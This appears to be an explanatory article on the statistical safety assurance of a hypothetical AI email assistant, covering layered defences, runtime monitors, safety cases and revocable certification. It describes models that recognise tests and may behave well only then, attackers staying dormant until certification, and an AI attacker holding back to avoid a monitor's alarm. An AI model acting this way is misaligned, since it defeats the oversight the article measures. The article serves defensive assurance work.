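The fence, which revokes tools at the first untrusted read, suits this approach because Dongol proved that it works whatever the model outputs. Suppose the assistant sends replies to strangers automatically in only 0.1% of tasks and otherwise leaves them as drafts for the user to check and send. If the proof covers the other 99.9% of tasks, w is 0.001. With τ at 1 in 100 million, the developer needs about 300,000 clean trials, all drawn from the automatic replies, instead of 300 million.

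The reduction in trials depends heavily on w. If the assistant sent automatic replies in 20% of tasks, the developer would need 60 million trials. The fence theorem covers only leaks caused by injected instructions, so the developer has to check separately that the assistant's plans don't send private data even without an injection.

Finding suitable test tasks may be harder than running them. Ray and Thakkar can generate inputs directly from a region because they have a formula for the input distribution. The email assistant will send only about 1,000 automatic replies in its service life, so the developer would have to collect examples from hundreds of customers or write artificial ones, which might not resemble real mail.

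The value of w also needs evidence. If 10 of 10,000 logged tasks were automatic replies, the estimate is 0.1%, but the true share could plausibly be as high as 0.18%. Allowing a 2.5% chance of error for w and another 2.5% for the test raises the requirement to about 680,000 clean trials.

### When an attacker chooses the task

The small value of w applies to ordinary use. An attacker who learns that automatic replies are the weak point can send emails designed to trigger them. If attackers raise the share of automatic replies from 0.1% to 10%, the same 300,000 clean trials support a limit no lower than one leak per million tasks. The chance of at least one leak over the assistant's service life could then be as high as 63%, compared with the tolerated 1%.

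Software can prevent this increase by capping automatic replies at 1,000. It could also send a reply only when the user has requested one, since a stranger controls the email but not the user's request.

Neither measure limits p_R for an attacker. If some wording always causes a leak, the attacker needs only one automatic reply. The developer therefore needs either a guarantee that holds for every message in the region or evidence from attack campaigns aimed at that region. Ray and Thakkar leave adversarial choices to future work.

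### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Developers often put several defences in a row and multiply their failure rates. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much this can understate the risk. If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1, and their failures are independent, they all fail together once in 10 billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the probability that all ten fail is still 0.1.

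Two limits hold however the failures are related:

P(at least one part fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + …

P(all parts fail) ≤ the smallest of p₁, p₂, …

The sum applies when every part has to work, as with the assumptions behind a proof. The smallest rate applies when any one part is enough, as with filters that can each block a malicious email. For two filters that each miss 1% of malicious emails, the possibilities are:

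| How their misses are related | Both miss | At least one misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Fully correlated | 1% | 1% |
| Never on the same email | 0% | 2% |

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of malicious emails. Out of 100,000 malicious emails, 10 would get past both filters if their misses were independent, and 1,000 would if their misses were fully correlated. With a correlation coefficient of 0.3, about 307 would get through, which is about 30 times the number predicted by multiplying the two miss rates.

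### How dependent are real defences?

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this for software that reviews an agent's proposed actions. The test included 560 actions that should have been blocked. The defences were a set of 174 text-matching rules and several language models acting as judges.

| Pair of defences | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
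|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed. Judges from different vendors were not clearly more independent than judges from the same vendor. A developer who wants a second filter should therefore consider one that works differently, even if it is less accurate on its own.

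The rules still have to suit the task. They missed 52.9% of the actions that should have been blocked on a set of cloud and infrastructure tasks they were not written for. Yang found no sign of dependence, but that does not prove independence, and the result for the rules and the judge rests on only seven cases that both missed. No attacker adapted to the defences. An attacker who knew the rules could avoid them and then concentrate on the judge.

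The safest approach is to test the assembled system. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared measured failure rates for combined safeguards with predictions based on testing each one separately. The predictions were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. The combination also refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

### Calculating risk without assuming independence

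A runtime monitor sometimes has to combine uncertain judgements while the agent is working. Solko-Breslin and colleagues give the example of an agent that removes sensitive material from one file, merges the result with a second file and sends the merged file to an outsider. The first file has a 90% chance of being sensitive, the second has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time.

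Assuming independence, the calculation is:

1. The chance that sensitive material from the first file survives is 0.9 × 0.1 = 9%.
2. The chance that the merged file contains sensitive material from either source is 0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 27.2%.

Without that assumption, the chance that material from the first file survives could be as high as 10%, the smaller of 90% and 10%. Adding the 20% for the second file gives an upper limit of 30%. A monitor that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would stop the message under this calculation but allow it under the one that makes the assumption.

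Running the removal tool twice may not help. If it can't recognise a certain kind of secret, it will miss that kind both times, so the risk stays at 10% instead of falling to 1%.

In tests on sequences of computer commands, a monitor that assumed independence let through between 4% and 17% of the actions that an exact worst-case calculation would have blocked. The method that Solko-Breslin and colleagues propose let through none. However, each step adds another possible failure, so over a long task the method's upper limit on the probability of failure can rise towards 100%, and the monitor would then block almost everything.

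*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to whole systems. In an assume-guarantee design, each part guarantees something that the next part relies on. The paper's example is a care-home robot. One layer checks the robot's plan against instructions and policies, another checks that the surroundings are suitable, and the last controls the robot's movements.

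With illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%, the failure rates add up to 23%, so the chance that every layer works is at least 77%. A more precise figure requires the success rate of each layer in cases where the earlier layers have worked. If those rates are 94% for the surroundings check and 96% for movement control, the chance is 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 86%. This formula is exact without assuming independence, but the rates can be hard to estimate. Bensalem and colleagues also warn that several layers may fail together if they use the same language model.

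The paper also gives another formula as a lower bound. This formula adds back the chance that each pair of layers fails together. It is not a valid lower bound, because in the paper's own example it gives 83.0%, which is above the exact figure of 82.6% from the same failure rates.

The email assistant's fence depends on a similar chain. The mail software must label every outside message as untrusted, the monitor must revoke the tools when the model reads one, and no message may leave by another route. If each of these conditions fails in at most one task per billion, together they could account for up to three of the ten leaks per billion tasks that the developer tolerates. That leaves seven for automatic replies, so the number of clean trials needed rises from 300,000 to about 430,000.

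### A tested part and a part that may be perfect

An assumption behind a proof is often either true or false for the whole system, rather than failing at random from one task to the next. For example, either every tool call goes through the permission check or some route avoids it, and the developer may not know which. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed a way to handle this kind of doubt for a system with two safety channels, A and B, either of which can prevent a failure. A is complex and presumably has faults, but testers can measure its reliability. B is simple enough that it may be perfect.

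The two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied, because a situation that is difficult for A may also be difficult for B. However, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, explain that a different product gives a safe limit:

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect)

The system cannot fail if B is perfect, and for an imperfect B the formula uses the worst case, in which B fails whenever A does. B is either perfect or imperfect across all tasks, so its imperfection cannot coincide with A's difficult cases as its individual failures can.

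For the email assistant, A is the model's tendency to avoid forbidden tools and B is the permission check. Suppose the model requests a forbidden tool in one task in 10,000, and there is a 1% chance the check has a gap. The limit is one violation per million tasks, or an average of one over the assistant's service life.

All the tasks share the same check, so there is a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of a faulty check that could let through about 100. The lifetime risk of at least one violation is therefore at most 1%, even if an attacker makes the model request forbidden tools constantly. The earlier formula would give 63% for the same average number of violations, but it applies only to independent tasks.

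The weak point is the 1%, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A search for gaps can provide some evidence for it.

### A safety case for the email assistant

Engineers present this kind of combined argument as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a standard definition that begins "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", and traces the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

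*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) develops an example case for a coding agent. The case's main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. The case links this claim to evidence and records warrants (the conditions each step depends on) and defeaters (facts that would undermine a claim). The paper concludes only that the developers could make such a case once they have put the planned controls in place and gathered the evidence, not that the agent is ready for use.

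A case for the email assistant might rest on these hypothetical results:

| | Forbidden tool calls | Private data | Dosing advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | The permission check refuses every call outside the permitted list | The fence blocks leaks from injected instructions, except in automatic replies | None |
| Search | No route found around the check | Ten independent attack campaigns on automatic replies fail | 30 independent attempts to obtain advice fail |
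| Planted cases | The search finds 19 of 20 planted gaps | The detector finds at least 80% of leaks | The detector finds at least 80% of such replies |
| Sampling | Not needed if the proof applies | No leaks flagged in 500,000 automatic replies | No advice flagged in 500,000 ordinary tasks |
| Main assumptions | Every call goes through the check, and the permitted list is correct | Labels are correct, plans send nothing private, users check drafts, and test messages resemble real ones | Future requests resemble the sample, and planted replies resemble real ones |

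**Forbidden tool calls.** The proof covers anything the model might write, so the remaining doubt is about its assumptions. Finding 19 of 20 planted gaps is consistent with a detection rate as low as 75%. At that rate, a search that finds nothing multiplies the odds that there is no gap by four. If the developer initially put the chance of a gap at 1%, it falls to about 0.25%, which is also the limit on the lifetime risk. The developer can write:

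> No forbidden tool can run, whatever the model writes, if every call goes through the permission check and the permitted list is correct. A search for routes around the check found none, and the same search found 19 of 20 planted gaps.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) also treats the model as an adversary that could output anything, and argues that proof and adversarial testing cannot replace each other. It expects developers to reserve formal proofs for a few high-impact abilities, such as making payments, and to rely on testing for most others.

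After allowing for missed leaks, 500,000 trials without a detected leak of private data show, with 95% confidence, that the leak rate is at most 9.2 per million automatic replies. The software allows only 1,000 automatic replies, so the chance of an accidental leak over the service life is at most 0.92%. This just meets the 1% target, but a 0.1% chance of a gap in the fence would push the total above 1%.

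The evidence about attackers is much weaker. Ten failed campaigns are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per campaign, whereas the developer wanted at most 1 in 10,000. The evidence supports only this:

> In ordinary use, the chance of any private-data leak over the service life is at most 0.92%, at 95% confidence, if the stated assumptions hold. Ten attack campaigns on automatic replies failed, but this does not show that a determined attacker would fail.

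To make the stronger claim, the developer could remove automatic replies. Every reply would then be a draft, and protection would depend on the fence and on users reading each draft before sending it.

**Dosing advice.** No proof reduces the number of tasks that need testing, so the limit is the same as in the earlier sample report, 9.2 replies per million tasks. The permitted sentence is:

> For ordinary requests like those in the sample, this version gives dosing advice in at most 9.2 tasks per million on average, at 95% confidence. This limit does not cover users who deliberately try to get such advice.

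The original claim did include those users. If they make 100 attempts in a million tasks, the 30 failed attempts in testing are compatible with a success rate as high as 9.5%, which would add 9.5 replies. That raises the total limit to almost 19, well above the tolerated ten. Confidence also falls, because each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong and the chance that at least one is wrong could be 10%. Bringing the total down to ten would take about 375 failed attempts in testing instead of 30, even with a detector that never missed a success.

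## Keeping the claim true after release

A test result applies to one version of the assistant, with particular tools and kinds of mail. After release, the developer may switch to a newer model, edit the instructions or connect a new tool, and new customers may use the assistant differently. Even if nothing changes, real use may contain a trigger that the tests never included, such as one for a backdoor that no feasible test could have found. The assistant may also behave differently when nobody is testing it, and an attacker may wait until the tests are over.

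### Which changes void which evidence

A change rarely makes all the old evidence worthless. For the email assistant, the developer could use these rules:

| Change | Proof about the permission check | Failed attack campaigns | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model or instructions | Still holds | Void | Void |
| New tool or wider permissions | Void until rechecked | Void | Void for tasks that could use the tool |
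| New kinds of customer or mail | Still holds | Mostly still useful | Void unless adjusted for the new mixture |
| New method of attack | Still holds | Weaker, because nobody tried that method | Still holds for ordinary mail |

A new model also means measuring the detector's miss rate again, because the model may word its violations differently.

An updated system needs new tests even if earlier updates improved it. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of autonomous vehicles, points out that some updates make a system less reliable even when its reliability is improving overall. A forecast based on the overall trend would not reflect a bad update until the next failure.

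Throwing away all the old results can be wasteful, though. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. After 200 summer driving situations without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 89.9%, but only about 120 more failure-free summer situations would have the same effect.

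The car itself stays the same in this calculation, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. The email assistant's developer could use the method when new customers arrive, but couldn't use it to carry results over to a new model.

### Models that recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, each company's newest scored highest. These scores don't measure how often models consider the question unprompted.

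*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that a model's internal representations showed signs of recognising a test in about 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and 16% of cases in a test for destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations.

Anthropic has also looked at whether awareness of being tested affects what models choose to do. An automated judge found that internal awareness of the test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether this made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

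Research on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which artificially changing a model's awareness of tests altered its safety-related behaviour, but in different directions for different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. This is only somewhat reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

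In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so only the tests it fails to recognise are informative. If the email assistant recognised 80% of 3,000 clean trials, the other 600 would give an upper bound of 0.5% on the violation rate in use, instead of 0.1%. If it recognised all of them, the trials would give no upper bound.

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and more tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that an average score over test-like and realistic tasks cannot show whether a model behaves differently in the two settings. The developer has to measure behaviour in each setting separately, for example by comparing ordinary test prompts with copies of real tasks. Proofs about the permission check avoid the problem because the check refuses a forbidden call whether or not the model recognises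 a test.

### Why a final certificate is not enough

An attacker can also stay inactive until testing is over, as in the earlier experiment with a banking agent that passed every assessment. Singh compares this to cars that met emissions limits only during official tests, and proves that no statistical test alone can prevent it.

Suppose that certification is final and nobody inspects the system afterwards. An attacker with continuing access stays inactive until the assessor certifies the system. Until then, the assessor sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so the test must certify both equally often. Over the next H tasks, the attacker can cause an average number of extra violations of at least:

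H × (v − p) × (1 − γ)

Here v is the violation rate during the attack, p is the rate without it, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that the test certifies an unattacked system.

If an attacker could make the email assistant leak data in one task in 1,000, and unattacked systems passed the test at least 95% of the time, a million uninspected tasks would contain about 950 extra leaks. A longer or stricter test would reduce this number only by failing more of the unattacked systems.

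The theorem assumes that the attacker can tell when certification happens, but keeping the date secret may not help much. When Singh gave an AI attacker only unreliable clues about whether testing had ended, it still caused an average of 2.07 violations in eight tasks, compared with 1.41 when the clues were random. But some runs had missing results, and under the least favourable assumption about them, the difference could be due to chance.

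The developer can reduce v with restrictions enforced in code, since working restrictions stop even an attacker who waits. The alternative is to keep inspecting the assistant and make the certificate revocable.

### Revocable certification

Singh tested a monitor that could withdraw an AI system's permission to run at any time. The monitor compares an acceptable violation rate, set at 5% in the experiment, with a range of higher rates. Violations increase the evidence for a higher rate, and clean tasks reduce it. Once the evidence reaches 20, the system stops permanently. If the true rate never exceeds the acceptable one, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the monitor checks.

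The attacker was an AI system that knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. Each version of the experiment had 48 runs of up to 24 tasks:

| Monitoring after certification | Average violations per run | Average tasks carried out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.00 | 24.00 |
| Comparison with one higher rate | 4.71 | 16.69 |
| Comparison with a range of higher rates | 3.81 | 12.21 |

The monitor that used a range of rates stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 runs without an attack. But it also cut the number of tasks carried out by almost half, to an average of 12.21. Stopping early accounts for much of the fall in violations, since 12.21 tasks would have contained about six violations at the original rate of one in every two tasks. The attacker also held back to avoid setting off the alarm.

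Singh proves that, over long periods, the number of violations above the acceptable rate grows at most slightly faster than the square root of the number of tasks, instead of in proportion to it. This improves on final certification, but it assumes that the monitor sees the true result of every task. The method also can't undo violations that happen before the alarm, so it suits dosing advice, where the developer tolerates a few violations, better than private data.

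### How much evidence comes from use

A month without a reported violation is reassuring only if someone would have noticed one. As a rough rule, the amount of evidence is:

effective trials = tasks × share of tasks checked × detection rate

Suppose the assistant handled a million tasks without a known leak, but the developer relied on complaints, which would reveal only 5% of leaks. The record would be equivalent to 50,000 tasks in which every leak would be detected, so the upper bound on the leak rate would be 60 per million tasks instead of three. The same correction is needed when no canary alarm has gone off.

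The detection rate needs regular retesting with planted violations, especially since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

Human review can hide an agent's failures. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), from a company that sells controls for AI agents, considers when an agent's record justifies letting it act without approval. By the exact bound, ruling out a failure rate above 5% takes 59 clean runs. But if people rejected the bad actions, a clean record of approved actions shows only how safe the agent is with a reviewer. The email assistant's developer should therefore save each draft before the user edits it and count any private data in the draft as a violation, even if the user removed it.

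The paper also calculates that if the count restarts after each failure, an agent that fails 5% of the time would need an average of 392 approvals to achieve 59 clean runs in a row. The paper treats this as extra work, but restarting the count also invalidates the 95% confidence, as does repeating a test until one batch is clean.

### A staged release with numbers

Developers can limit the harm from a mistaken test result by releasing a system gradually. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this could work for a new aircraft. Test flights cannot show that the whole fleet will be safe for decades, but they may justify six months of flying with a few aircraft. The record from those flights can then support the next six months with a larger fleet.

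The email assistant's developer could do the same for dosing advice, with its limit of ten replies in a million ordinary tasks. Suppose that 100,000 realistic test tasks produced no flagged replies, and that the detector finds at least 80% of such replies. It checks every task in use too, and the developer expands the release only while it has found no violations:

| Stage | Tasks in this stage | Upper bound before the stage, per million tasks | Most violations to expect in the stage, on average |
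|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 46 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 80,000 | 38 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 300,000 | 23 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 600,000 | 9.2 | 5.5 |

Before stage 3, for example, the assistant has completed 200,000 clean tasks, including the tests. At an 80% detection rate, these count as 160,000 trials. If we split the 5% chance of error between the detection rate and the clean record as before, the upper bound is 3.69/160,000, or 23 per million.

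After stage 3, the bound falls to 9.2 per million. If the violation rate is constant, this bound applies to all one million tasks, including those in earlier stages, so the expected total is at most 9.2 violations. The last column should not be added up, because its earlier figures are based on weaker evidence about the same rate.

The result depends on checking nearly every real task. If the detector had checked only a tenth of them, the bound after stage 3 would be 33 per million. Combining test and real tasks also assumes that they have the same violation rate. The bound from the 400,000 real tasks alone would be 11.5 per million, slightly above the limit.

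Staged release is far slower for private data. After 500,000 automatic replies without a leak, a developer who wanted at most a 1% chance of a leak in the next stage could justify sending only about 1,700 more, even with perfect detection.

### Checking the results continuously

Monitoring a released system means checking the results repeatedly. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that ordinary confidence intervals do not account for this. The bounds in the staged release remain valid under repeated checking because the count ends at the first flagged violation. An assistant that had produced a violation by stage 2 could not reach stage 3 with a clean record.

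This rule is strict, however. An assistant that gave dosing advice in five tasks per million, half the tolerated rate, would have about an 80% chance of producing a flagged reply during the first three stages. Singh's sequential test, described earlier, allows some violations but needs more evidence. With a reference rate of five per million, ruling out ten per million takes about 600,000 effective trials if none contains a violation, and about 140,000 more for each violation. The betting method from Li and colleagues can serve the same purpose for new types of failure.

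### Logs and sampled review

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs with too little detail can lead assessors to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to interpret the logs cautiously. The paper's example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car. If the log records only that the monitor made an error, assessors can't tell whether it braked unnecessarily or missed a hazard.

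For each task, the email assistant's log should record the software version, what the model read, every tool request, including refused ones, and the final message. A forbidden call that the permission check blocks is not a violation, but a sudden increase in such calls could mean an attack has begun. The logs contain private data, so the developer has to restrict access to them.

People should also read a random sample of replies that the detector did not flag. If they read 10,000 and find no dosing advice, the upper bound on missed violations is 300 per million tasks, which is far too high to support the claim. If software could reliably pick out the 1% of tasks that mention medicines, where violations are more likely, 10,000 clean replies from that group would lower the bound to three per million tasks overall.

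### A rule for withdrawal

The developer should write the withdrawal rule before release, when there is less pressure to explain away a bad result. A single confirmed forbidden tool call shows that an assumption behind the proof is false, so the developer should disable the tool at once. If a leak in an automatic reply is confirmed, the developer should turn off automatic replies and leave users to check every draft.

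Dosing advice needs a statistical rule, because some violations are allowed under the claim. A simple version compares the tolerated rate of ten violations per million tasks with a clearly unacceptable rate of 50 per million. An evidence score starts at 1, and each confirmed violation multiplies it by five, while each clean task reduces it by about 0.004%. The developer withdraws the assistant if the score reaches 20. Three violations in the first 45,000 tasks after release would trigger withdrawal, but one would not. If the true rate stays at or below ten per million, the chance of ever withdrawing the assistant by mistake is at most 5%.

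This version can miss rates between 10 and about 25 per million, because clean tasks reduce the evidence faster than violations increase it. Comparing the tolerated rate with a range of higher rates, as Singh's better monitor does, reduces this weakness.

The assistant should also lose its certificate when the conditions behind it no longer hold, even if nobody has found a violation. This could happen if the model is updated without testing, the mixture of mail changes greatly, or a detector starts to miss more planted cases. The developer can then return to an earlier stage or version while gathering new evidence. The report on any repaired version should list the versions that failed.
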